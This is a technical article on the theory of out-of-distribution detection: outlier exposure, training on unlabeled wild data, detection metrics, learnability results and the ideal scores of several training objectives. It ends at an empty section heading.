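# The theory of training out-of-distribution detectors on surrogate or unlabeled outliers

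## Outlier exposure and the data it trains on

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that a machine learning model was built to handle. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained to tell ten handwritten digits apart will label a photograph of a horse as one of those digits. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an automated diagnosis system that is given a patient with a disease absent from its training data. A confident diagnosis of some other disease could then lead to a fatal treatment decision.

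In-distribution (ID) data are the inputs the classifier is meant to handle, and P_in is their distribution. Inputs from any other distribution are outliers. Test outliers are the ones that appear in use, and their distribution, P_test, is unknown in advance. Some are near outliers, which closely resemble ID data (for example, a different set of animal photographs when the ID data are also animal photographs), and some are far outliers, such as random noise.

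A natural way to detect outliers is to check the classifier's own confidence. The last step of a typical network, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into one probability per class, and the largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. Its value alone is a poor guide to whether the classifier should be trusted. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average top probability of 91%. But they also found that outliers tend to get a lower top probability than ID inputs do, so it is useful for comparing inputs even where it is useless as a measure of confidence. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tests 21 detectors on 56 image models, starts from the observation that modern networks still often give confident wrong answers on outliers.

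### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector of this sort computes a score for each input, accepts the input as ID if the score reaches a threshold, and flags it as an outlier otherwise. Its false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of outliers it accepts.

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 4 outliers. Sixteen of the ID images score 0.9 or more, two score 0.8, one scores 0.7 and one scores 0.5. The outliers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and accepts one of the four outliers, a miss rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 rejects all four outliers but also flags four ID images, which raises the false-alarm rate to 20%.

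The usual metric for comparing detectors is FPR95, the miss rate (the share of outliers accepted as ID) at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. This threshold corresponds to a false-alarm limit of a = 0.05, and a lower FPR95 is better. In the example, FPR95 is 25%.

The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random outlier, counting ties as half. In the example, the 20 ID images and 4 outliers form 80 pairs. The outlier at 0.8 scores below 16 ID images and ties with two, which counts as 17 pairs. The outlier at 0.6 scores below 19 ID images, and the last two outliers score below all 20. The total is 76 of 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 95%. Random scores would give 50% on average. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the AUROC as long as their order stays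 the same.

Neither measure depends on how common outliers are. Plain accuracy does, so Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided it. Even a detector that accepts everything gets 20 of these 24 images right.

The name FPR95 is used for two different quantities. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the example, that means catching all four outliers, which gives an FPR95 of 20%, compared with 25% under the other convention. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

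### Three training situations

What a detector can learn depends on the data its builders have. In the most restrictive case, they have only labeled ID data, and a good deal of research assumes this case. *AP-OOD* (2026) sorts detection methods into three groups. Post-hoc methods compute a score from a trained network, and training-time methods change how the network trains. Methods in these two groups mostly use only labeled ID data. The third group is outlier exposure.

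Outlier exposure needs a second dataset of surrogate outliers, typically collected from the web. Anything that overlaps with the ID data is removed so that the learner can treat every item as an outlier. P_aux denotes the distribution of these surrogates. Bitterwolf and colleagues think it is often reasonable to assume that such a dataset is available, but not that it is related to the outliers the system will meet. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) go further in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, stating that surrogate outliers can differ arbitrarily from real ones.

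Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, took that mismatch as one reason to look for another source. Their other reason was the labor of collecting and cleaning. A classifier in use receives a stream of inputs anyway, outliers included, and its operators can simply keep them. The catch is that nobody has marked which are which. These unlabeled inputs are wild data, and their distribution is a mixture:

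P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out

Here P_out is the distribution of the outliers in the stream and π is their share. With π = 0.1, a collection of 10,000 wild images holds about 1,000 outliers, but the learner isn't told which images those are. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the setting stationary if the outliers at test time come from the same distribution, so that P_test equals P_out, and non-stationary otherwise. Later papers that use this set-up include *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) and *Medix* (2025).

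Wild data probably resemble future outliers more than a scraped surrogate dataset does, but they are not necessarily the better choice. The learner must first separate the outliers from the mixture or find an objective that works without doing so, while surrogate data require neither.

### The outlier exposure objective

Hendrycks and colleagues argued for outlier exposure (OE) on practical grounds. A detector could in principle model the whole distribution of ID data and flag whatever is improbable, but this is hard for images. They found that a leading density model of the time, trained on photographs of objects, assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the objects. Learning cues that separate ID data from a large and varied set of other data is easier, and the other data is easy to collect. They also objected to tuning a detector on samples of the outliers used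 to test it, as some earlier methods did, since a real system has no samples of the anomalies it will encounter.

For a classifier f with K classes, where f_k(x) is the probability that f gives to class k on input x, training minimizes

average of −log f_y(x) over labeled ID data (x, y) + λ · average of H(U; f(x)) over surrogate outliers x

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss, the only term in standard training. It is zero when the network puts probability 1 on the correct class y and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

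The right-hand term is new, and it concerns only surrogates. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each class probability 1/K, and H is the cross-entropy between it and the network's prediction:

H(U; f(x)) = −(1/K) · [log f_1(x) + … + log f_K(x)]

This loss is smallest, at log K, when the prediction is uniform. With ten classes, a uniform prediction gives a loss of about 2.30 (in natural logarithms), while a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives about 4.15. Training therefore pushes the network toward uniform predictions on surrogates, while the classification loss keeps its predictions confident on ID data. The maximum softmax probability then serves as the score, though it is not obvious exactly what it estimates.

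λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values on separate validation outliers and aimed to keep the loss of classification accuracy negligible. They mostly fine-tuned an already trained classifier, for ten epochs in the image experiments.

The general form of their method allows any loss that pushes the detector's output on surrogates away from its output on ID data, including losses that don't involve classes. For a density model, they used a ranking loss, which penalizes the model unless it assigns an ID example a higher probability than a surrogate by a set margin.

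The uniform target came from *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017), which proposed a "confidence loss" that penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. That divergence is H(U; f(x)) minus the constant log K, so the same prediction minimizes both losses. Lee and colleagues thought the space of possible outliers too large to sample, and trained a second network to generate artificial ones close to the ID data, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded real outliers.

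For classifiers of small photographs, the outlier exposure experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, minus any images that also appeared in the ID datasets. For larger photographs they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and for text, sentences from Wikipedia. Average detection improved on every task, including on kinds of outlier absent from training. Tiny Images has since gone out of use because it contains offensive and prejudicial pictures. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on a cleaned subset of 300,000 images.

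Hendrycks and colleagues kept the surrogate set disjoint from the test outliers. This is sensible, since testing a detector on images it had trained on would prove little. But the rule only excludes shared images, so the two sets could still be very similar or have nothing in common.

Researchers still use the objective in nearly its original form, though some criticize its uniform target. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and that a uniform target trains the network to discard this similarity. They instead use the network's own prediction on the surrogate, softened by dividing the raw outputs by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying the softmax. The network learns T along with its other parameters. The target approaches uniform as T grows, so OE is the limiting case. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs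 in 100 classes, the change lowered FPR95 by 9.11 percentage points for far outliers but by only 0.64 for near ones. On the two other datasets they report, the gains were between 2 and 2.6 points. The method improves what the network learns from each surrogate, but it still draws surrogates from P_aux, which leaves open what happens in regions that P_aux does not cover.

Wang and colleagues express the difficulty as two sums. The builder wants a low ID loss plus λ times the loss on test outliers, but training minimizes the ID loss plus λ times the loss on surrogates. If the surrogate distribution P_aux and the test outlier distribution P_test are the same, the two sums are equal on average, and the only other requirement is enough data. If the distributions differ, some further assumption has to relate the two sums.

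### Learning with a guarantee

The standard theory of when learning works is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner receives labeled examples and picks a decision rule from a hypothesis class, the set of rules it may choose from, such as all the ways to split a plane in two with a straight line. The class is PAC learnable if, for any positive error tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size large enough that, whatever the distribution of the examples, the learner's rule has an error within ε of the best rule in the class with probability at least 1 − δ.

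Such guarantees work by eliminating rules that misclassify training examples. Suppose a class has 32 rules, one of them perfect, and both tolerances are 0.05. Any rule that errs on more than 5% of inputs has less than a 0.95 chance of classifying a random example correctly, so its chance of classifying 130 in a row correctly is less than 0.95^130, or about 0.0013. Even if 31 of the rules are that bad, the chance that any of them classifies all 130 correctly is at most about 4%. A learner that picks any rule with no errors on the 130 examples is therefore probably approximately correct.

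Most interesting classes contain infinitely many rules, so counting rules can't measure how flexible a class is. The VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures flexibility by the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a line, which label everything above the cut-off positive, have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single point either way but can't label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3. In ordinary two-class learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

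Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, apply a further distinction from this theory to OOD detection. A problem is uniformly learnable if one sample size suffices for every allowed distribution. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always succeeds with enough examples, but the number needed may depend on the distribution. The distinction matters because some detection problems are only non-uniformly learnable.

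All of this assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The elimination argument catches a bad rule because training examples fall where the rule is wrong as often as test inputs will. Outlier detection from ID data alone drops this assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri describe that problem as roughly PAC learning with every example of one label withheld from training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, conclude that no guarantee can then hold for every distribution, as ordinary guarantees do, and that any positive result has to restrict which ID data and outliers may occur together. Surrogates supply some examples of the missing label, though perhaps not from the regions where test outliers will fall.

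### Five cells

In a toy example, all possible inputs are divided into five cells, A to E, and the detector accepts or flags each cell as a whole. The table gives the probability that an input of each kind falls in each cell.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID data (P_in) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate outliers (P_aux) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Test outliers, C–D kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
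| Test outliers, E kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cell A holds typical ID data. B and C hold rarer ID data that some surrogates resemble. D holds only surrogates, and E holds no training data.

The surrogates approximate the C–D outliers fairly well. They occasionally fall in B, where these test outliers never do, and they fall in C a little less often than the test outliers. The density ratio P_test/P_aux is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 in C and 1 in D. It is never large, so P_aux covers these outliers. A builder can therefore use the training data to compare the false alarms and misses from two options. Flagging only D causes no false alarms but misses half the C–D outliers. Flagging C as well catches them all, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The better option depends on the false-alarm limit.

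For the E outliers the ratio is 1 divided by 0, and the training data contain none of them. Each of the five cells can be accepted or flagged, so the hypothesis class is small, with 2^5 = 32 rules and a VC dimension of 5. The rule that flags only C and D misses every E outlier, while the rule that flags C, D and E catches them all. But the two rules give the same answer on every training example, so elimination can never separate them, whether there are 130 examples or a billion.

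The same is true of the OE objective. With λ = 0.5, the classification loss has weight 0.1 in cell C and the uniformity loss has weight 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so training settles on a compromise between them. In E both weights are zero, so the network can output anything there without changing the objective.

A real network does not treat its inputs as separate cells, so what it learns in D affects its outputs in E, sometimes for the better. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two clusters of points in the plane, inside a square running from −50 to 50 in each direction, with 100 artificial outliers. When the outliers were scattered over the whole square, the network remained overconfident near the clusters. When all 100 came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the clusters, and its predictions were close to uniform everywhere else, including the outer region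 where it had seen no outliers.

In their 2017 image experiments, training on surrogate outliers helped one classifier detect an unseen kind of outlier but not another. A classifier of house numbers, trained with photographs of objects as surrogates, caught every outlier from LSUN, a set of scene photographs it had never seen. Ordinary training had missed 53.7% of them (with 95% of ID inputs accepted). With the roles swapped, a classifier of objects trained with house numbers as surrogates caught 99.8% of new house numbers, but its miss rate on LSUN was 89.5%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. Both experiments used the same loss function, and both detectors were nearly perfect on their surrogates, so neither fact could have been used to predict which one would fail on LSUN. If neither the training data nor the objective settles how a detector should treat cell E, any verdict on it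 needs some other justification.

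## What can be learned from in-distribution data alone

A detector trained without any outliers can still catch the E outliers of the five-cell example by accepting the cells where ID data have appeared and flagging the rest. Once the training data include examples from A, B and C, this rule flags only D and E, so it catches every E outlier and raises no false alarms. It misses half of the C–D outliers, because they fall in C. The rule makes sense if outliers never fall where ID data do, but ID data alone can't show whether that is true.

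The theory of the subject states such assumptions in terms of domains. A domain is a pair of distributions, P_in and P_test, and a domain space is the collection of domains that the learner must be ready for. The learner knows the domain space but not which domain it faces, and it receives examples from P_in only. If π is the share of outliers among the inputs in use, the learner's error, or risk, is

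risk = (1 − π) · false-alarm rate + π · miss rate

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable for a hypothesis class if some learner's average risk approaches that of the best rule in the class as examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every domain in the space. (They also count confusions between ID classes as errors, which matters little for the results below.)

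### Overlapping distributions

The training data carry no information about π, so Fang and colleagues require a learner to do well whatever π is. Overlap between P_in and P_test makes this impossible, even for a learner that knows both distributions exactly.

In the earlier example with C–D outliers, the right treatment of A, B and D is obvious, but C contains 10% of ID data and 50% of outliers. If π is the fraction of all inputs that are outliers, accepting C adds 0.5π to the risk and flagging it adds 0.1(1 − π). When π is 50%, accepting adds 0.25 and flagging adds 0.05. When π is 2%, accepting adds 0.01 and flagging adds 0.098. Flagging is better only when π exceeds 1/6, and the learner has to choose without knowing whether it does.

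The general version of this argument is a necessary condition that Fang and colleagues call the linear condition. For every π,

lowest risk = (1 − π) · lowest false-alarm rate + π · lowest miss rate

where each minimum is over the whole class, so different rules may achieve the three minima. A learner's choice can't depend on π, which means that its average risk, plotted against π, is a straight line. It can approach the lowest possible risk at every π only if that is a straight line too. In the example, accepting everything gives no false alarms and flagging everything gives no misses, so the condition demands zero risk throughout. The lowest risk actually rises to about 0.083 at π = 1/6 and then falls again. Any overlap produces a bump like this if the class can reach zero false alarms and zero misses separately. It follows that no class with at least two different accept-or-flag rules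 is learnable over the space of all domains.

This result is narrower than it sounds, because the learner knows where the outliers are and lacks only π. When the learner is told π in advance, as in Garov and Chaudhuri, overlap alone no longer rules out learning. A fixed false-alarm limit also removes the conflict. With a = 0.1, flagging C and D is the best policy at every π. The bump is also slight where the overlap is slight, so a learner can fail this test and still perform nearly as well as possible.

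AUROC doesn't depend on π, but Fang and colleagues showed in their 2024 extension that it has a different conflict. Suppose ID data fall equally often on two inputs, x and z. If every outlier falls on x, the best ranking scores x below z and has an AUROC of 75%. If every outlier falls on z instead, the reverse ranking is best, with the same AUROC. The training data are identical in both cases, and any one ranking has an average AUROC of 50% across them.

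### Disjoint supports

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its probability lies. If P_in and P_test have disjoint supports, the rule that accepts exactly the points in the support of P_in is perfect, but the hypothesis class may not contain that rule.

Suppose inputs are numbers and each rule accepts one interval. ID data fall equally often on 1 and 3, and every outlier falls on 2. Any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2, so the learner can either accept all three numbers, at a risk of π, or reject half the ID data, at a risk of (1 − π)/2. The lowest risk is the smaller of the two, so it again rises and then falls as π grows, even though the distributions don't overlap.

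Intervals have VC dimension 2, and Fang and colleagues prove that other classes of finite VC dimension fail in the same way. Their theorem covers the space of all domains in which ID data and outliers have disjoint supports. It needs only two mild conditions: each input is flagged by at least one rule, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. Finite VC dimension guarantees success in ordinary learning, but here it contributes to the failure, because such a class has too few rules to match every possible arrangement of ID data and outliers.

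Neural networks of a fixed size usually have finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that a suitable architecture makes detection learnable over all disjoint domains if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a learner can memorize the training examples and accept only inputs it has seen. This rule never misses an outlier, and with m possible inputs and n training examples, its average false-alarm rate is at most m/(2.718n). For the five cells and 100 examples, that is under 2%. The number of possible digital images is also finite, but there are about 10^7,398 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the bound is far above 100% for any realistic training set and guarantees nothing.

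The more useful positive results come from restricting the domain space. Fang and colleagues find that if the space contains finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate against every outlier distribution that could accompany it.

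Another of their results assumes a known reference measure μ, such as the uniform distribution over a bounded region. An equal mixture of ID data and outliers must have a density relative to μ that stays between 1/b and b. Detection is then learnable if the class has limited capacity and contains a perfect rule for each domain. The upper limit implies that P_test never exceeds 2b times μ, which is effectively a coverage assumption with μ in place of P_aux.

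### Accepting only what cannot be an outlier

Garov and Chaudhuri do not restrict the rules a learner can use, and ask which domain spaces are learnable. They focus on domains for which a perfect rule exists, and prove that knowing π in advance does not affect learnability in this case. Their non-uniform learner draws ID examples until it determines that it has enough, and it must eventually stop.

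The basic method, the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure, considers every domain in the space whose ID support contains all the training examples, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the outlier support of every one of these domains. The true domain is always among them, so the procedure never misses an outlier. Its only possible error is flagging ID data, and a learner can measure how often this happens on fresh ID examples. If this false-alarm rate tends to zero in every domain as the training set grows, the learner can keep sampling until the rate is low enough, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

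The results depend on the conditions that every domain in the space must satisfy. "Bounded" means that all in-distribution (ID) supports have a diameter below some known R.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Only with a further condition; bounded ID supports suffice |
| Disjoint supports, and ID or outlier density Hölder continuous | Yes | Only with a further condition; bounded ID supports suffice |
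| Disjoint supports, and convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, and ID data with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if bounded |

**Disjoint supports.** Suppose ID data are uniform between 0 and 1, and let y be any point in that interval. In another domain, ID data avoid a tiny gap around y, the probability from the gap moves to a point outside the interval, and every outlier falls exactly on y. The gap can be small enough to contain no training examples, so the procedure has to flag y unless y is a training example. The same argument applies to every other point in the interval, so the procedure flags practically all ID data.

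Every other learner has the same problem. On uniform data, a learner almost always stops within some number M of examples. If the gap has width w, the chance that none of those M examples falls in it is at least 1 − Mw, and in that case the learner can't distinguish the two domains. However large M is, some domain has a gap so narrow that all M examples will probably miss it. A learner that reliably flags y when y is an outlier must therefore also flag it when the data are uniform, and this holds for every y. Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that every learner has an average risk of at least π(1 − π) in some domain. When half the inputs are outliers, this bound is 0.25, compared with a risk of 0.5 for flipping a coin.

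The same construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the hypothesis class is learnable in the ordinary sense and contains suitable rules for the domains. The class of rules that accept every input but one has VC dimension 1, and it contains a perfect rule for each domain with a gap, the rule that flags only y. But the learner has no way to find y. In Garov and Chaudhuri's statement of the conjecture, each domain must have a good rule of its own, which is a weaker condition than compatibility. The counterexample can also satisfy compatibility if each gap has only one possible outlier, at its midpoint.

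If every outlier is more than a fixed distance τ from the in-distribution (ID) support, a learner can safely accept every point within τ of a training example. As the training set grows, the accepted region expands to cover nearly all ID data.

The number of examples needed depends on how widely the ID data spread. If their support has diameter below R in d dimensions, it can be covered by fewer than (2√d · R/τ)^d cubes, each small enough that one training example inside it prevents false alarms throughout the cube. With M cubes, (M/ε) · ln(M/δ) examples keep the false-alarm rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In two dimensions, with R = 10τ and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 800 cubes and about 155,000 examples.

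Without a bound on the spread, no sample size is enough for every domain. For any sample size N, a domain can consist of 3N points in a row, 2τ apart, where 2N points hold equal shares of the ID data and the other N hold the outliers. A sample of N ID examples reveals at most N of the points. The unseen points hold at least half the ID data and all the outliers, and the sample gives no way to distinguish the two.

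**Hölder-continuous densities.** A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ for some constants C and γ. The learner must know both constants. The bound limits how steeply the density can rise, so it rules out an outlier distribution concentrated on one point in a tiny gap.

Suppose the outlier density is Hölder continuous, meaning that its values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most C · r^γ. The density is zero at every ID example because the supports are disjoint, so it is at most C · r^γ within a distance r of any example. The learner divides the space into cubes of diameter r and accepts every point in a cube that contains an ID example. If the accepted cubes have total volume V, the learner wrongly accepts at most a fraction C · r^γ · V of outliers, which it can make small by its choice of r.

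If the ID density is Hölder continuous, ID data must thin out near any outlier. The learner then accepts only cubes that contain many examples and flags the sparse ones, which hold few ID inputs. Both versions allow outliers up to the edge of the ID data, so they cover some near outliers that the fixed-distance assumption excludes.

**Convex ID support.** If the ID support is convex, it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. It therefore also contains the training examples' convex hull, the smallest convex region around them, so the learner can safely accept the hull. On a line, this even works uniformly. In a plane, it can fail badly, for example when nearly all ID data lie on the edge of a disk. The hull of any finite sample is then a polygon that touches the edge only at the examples, so it leaves out almost all the ID data. The learner can't safely accept the arcs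 between examples either, because in another domain the ID support is missing a thin slice of the disk and the outlier lies on that slice's arc.

If ID data have a density, none of their probability lies exactly on the edge, and the hull of the examples eventually captures nearly all of it. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution. The density can concentrate near the corners of a polygon with far more corners than the learner has examples, and any of those corners might belong to the outliers instead.

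### Why finite VC dimension is not enough

The arguments about the row of points and the polygon both rely on arbitrarily large sets of points that can be split between ID data and outliers in every possible way. Garov and Chaudhuri define the VC dimension of a domain space as the size of the largest set with this property. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that detection is not uniformly learnable if this dimension is infinite and the space allows probability to shift freely within each support. For some domain, the learner's average risk is then at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. A generalized version replaces points with small regions so that it also applies to distributions with densities.

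Unlike in ordinary learning, a finite dimension does not guarantee learnability here. In the domains with a gap, all the outliers fall on a single point, so no set of two points can consist entirely of outliers. The domain space therefore has dimension 1, yet it is not even non-uniformly learnable.

Simplifying the ID supports, whose variety this dimension hardly reflects, doesn't restore uniform learnability. In another example from the same paper, inputs are positive integers, every outlier is the same unknown integer m, and the ID support is all the other positive integers. The ID supports and the outlier supports each have VC dimension 1. Most ID data are spread evenly over the integers up to some n, excluding m. If n is at least twice the sample size, at least half of those integers are absent from the sample, including m. A learner that accepts unseen integers misses every outlier,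 while one that flags them raises false alarms on a large share of ID data. A non-uniform learner does succeed here, because it can keep memorizing integers until unseen ID integers are rare.

A finite VC dimension helps ordinary learning because it makes training error a reliable estimate of the error on new data, for all rules at once. ID examples provide such an estimate only for the false alarm rate. If n is large, the rules "accept everything except m" raise almost no false alarms for any m up to n, whether the rule is right or wrong. The rules differ in their miss rates, but ID data contain no evidence about those.

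### Do the assumptions hold for images?

Image data meet the boundedness condition automatically. If each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, two color images of 32 by 32 pixels are at most about 55 apart. But the sample size that boundedness guarantees to be sufficient is impractically large. With τ at a tenth of that distance, the bound on the number of cubes is about 10^9,353.

Convexity is implausible for raw pixels, because the average of two ID photographs, such as a half-transparent cat over a half-transparent truck, would also have to count as ID data.

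Smoothness is harder to judge. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that familiar distributions such as the Gaussian have Hölder-continuous densities. But a Gaussian density is never zero, so if ID data were Gaussian and the supports were disjoint, there could be no outliers. The assumption requires densities that fall smoothly to zero, and no finite sample can distinguish those from densities that only become very small.

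Whether the supports are disjoint depends on the outliers. Fang and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption when the images differ in both content and style, as handwritten digits and color photographs do. They warn that near outliers may overlap with ID data, for instance when the ID set is CIFAR-10 and the outliers come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes.

A fixed distance might be easier to obtain in a trained network's features, which have far fewer dimensions than the image's pixels, and several practical detectors measure distance there. But separation between images doesn't guarantee separation between their features. A network trained to tell cats from trucks doesn't need to keep whatever distinguishes a truck from a bus, so it may give both nearly the same features. *Position*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, argues more broadly that detectors built on the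 features or uncertainty of such classifiers answer the wrong question.

All the negative results concern the worst domain in a space, but nobody chooses benchmark outliers to fall in a gap between a detector's training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that an average-case analysis would be more favorable, and they concede that their positive results don't yet explain how well detectors do in practice.

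ID data cannot test the assumptions about outliers. A builder can estimate a false-alarm rate from ID examples, but the distance τ and the smoothness of the outlier density describe inputs that are absent from the training set. Sample outliers would provide some evidence. A single outlier closer than τ to an ID example would refute the fixed-distance assumption, but distant outliers, however many, cannot confirm it for kinds of outlier missing from the sample.

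## What a detector trained on outliers estimates

Training a network to tell a sample from P_in apart from a sample from P_aux is close to ordinary two-class learning. What the network estimates depends on the training objective. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the ideal solution of several objectives, meaning the output a perfectly flexible network would reach with unlimited data. Methods that look unrelated often have the same ideal ranking of inputs, but outlier exposure (OE) has a different one.

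### Telling two samples apart

A binary discriminator has a single output q(x) between 0 and 1, and its training minimizes

average of −log q(x) over ID data + λ · average of −log(1 − q(x)) over surrogate outliers

A perfectly flexible network can set its output at each input separately, so it is enough to look at one input x, which contributes

−P_in(x) · log q − λ · P_aux(x) · log(1 − q)

The derivative with respect to q is zero when P_in(x)/q = λ · P_aux(x)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives the ideal output:

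s1(x) = p(i|x) = P_in(x) / (P_in(x) + λ · P_aux(x))

Here p(i|x) is the probability that x is ID, in a stream with λ surrogate outliers for every ID input.

Ranking inputs this way doesn't require knowing how common outliers will be. If r is the density ratio P_in(x)/P_aux(x), then s1 = r/(r + λ), which increases with r for any positive λ. For example, inputs with ratios of 3 and 0.25 score 0.75 and 0.2 when λ is 1, and 0.6 and 0.11 when λ is 2, so their order stays the same.

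The usual metrics depend only on how a score orders the inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and outlier distributions if and only if one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. To see why this condition is necessary, consider the case where all the ID data are at one input x and all the outliers are at another input z. The AUROC is then 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on whether x scores above, equal to or below z. Two scores that have the same AUROC in every such case must therefore order every pair of inputs the same way. Such scores also have the same FPR95.

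So s1 is equivalent to the density ratio. If the test outliers come from P_aux, no other score can detect them better, because thresholding the ratio is optimal under any false-alarm limit, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

The same reasoning applies to density models, which train on ID data alone and use P_in(x) as the score. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, uniform noise has density 1 everywhere. Putting P_aux(x) = 1 into the formula gives P_in(x)/(P_in(x) + λ), which rises with P_in(x). A perfect density model therefore ranks inputs in the same order as a perfect discriminator between ID data and uniform noise.

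This helps explain why a density model could give photographs of house numbers a higher probability than the photographs of objects it was trained on. A network that learns to tell photographs from noise probably learns little about how photographs differ from each other. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator on CIFAR-10 images and uniform noise, and compared it with two density models. All three separated the images from noise perfectly. On seven other kinds of outlier, the discriminator had an average AUROC of 46% and the density models 57% and 58%, all close to chance.

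However, the three models did not all fail on the same datasets. On house numbers, the discriminator had an AUROC of 71%, while the density models had 7% and 21%. The equivalence applies to ideal solutions, and a training sample of noise almost never contains anything like a photograph, so training hardly constrains how either kind of model scores one.

### Adding the class labels

Most detectors of this kind must also classify inputs. Let p_k(x) be the probability that an ID input at x belongs to class k, and let m(x) be the largest of these probabilities. The maximum softmax probability of an ideal classifier trained on ID data alone would be m(x), which contains no information about where outliers fall.

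**Background class.** One way to combine the two tasks is to give the classifier an extra class, number K + 1, and label every surrogate outlier with it. The ideal outputs are then the true class probabilities in the mixed data, p(i|x) · p_k(x) for each real class and 1 − p(i|x) for the background class. One minus the background output is s1 again. The largest output among the real classes is a second score:

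s2(x) = p(i|x) · m(x)

An input needs both a high probability of being ID and a clear class to score well on s2. The same trained network supplies both scores, so the choice between them is easy to overlook. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant diseases, adds a sixth output to a five-class network and uses it as the outlier score. This amounts to using s1. The paper treats the result as a rough upper bound on performance when the builder has labeled examples of the right outliers.

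**Outlier exposure.** OE has no extra output. Its classification loss and its uniformity loss both act on the same K probabilities, so at a single input x the objective is

−Σ_k [P_in(x) · p_k(x) + λ · P_aux(x)/K] · log f_k(x)

This is a cross-entropy with the bracketed quantities as weights. A cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the weights, and the weights add up to P_in(x) + λ · P_aux(x). Dividing by that total gives the ideal prediction:

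f_k(x) = p(i|x) · p_k(x) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

The network's output is thus a blend of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, and the more likely x is to be an outlier, the more uniform the blend. The maximum softmax probability, which OE uses as its score, becomes

s3(x) = p(i|x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

**Energy training.** This method, from 2020, also keeps the K outputs but uses their overall size. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_k), where z_k are the raw outputs before the softmax. Training adds a squared penalty for ID inputs with energy above a level m_in and another for outliers with energy below a higher level m_out. Adding a constant to every raw output shifts the energy but leaves the softmax unchanged, so an ideal network can satisfy the energy penalties and the classification loss independently. Between the two levels, the energy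 that minimizes the expected penalty is the weighted average

p(i|x) · m_in + (1 − p(i|x)) · m_out

With energy levels of −20 and −5, an input with p(i|x) = 0.75 gets an energy of −16.25, and one with p(i|x) = 0.2 gets −8. Lower energy means a higher p(i|x), so negative energy is equivalent to s1. Despite its different motivation, the method has the same ideal ranking as the plain discriminator.

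### The five cells with two classes

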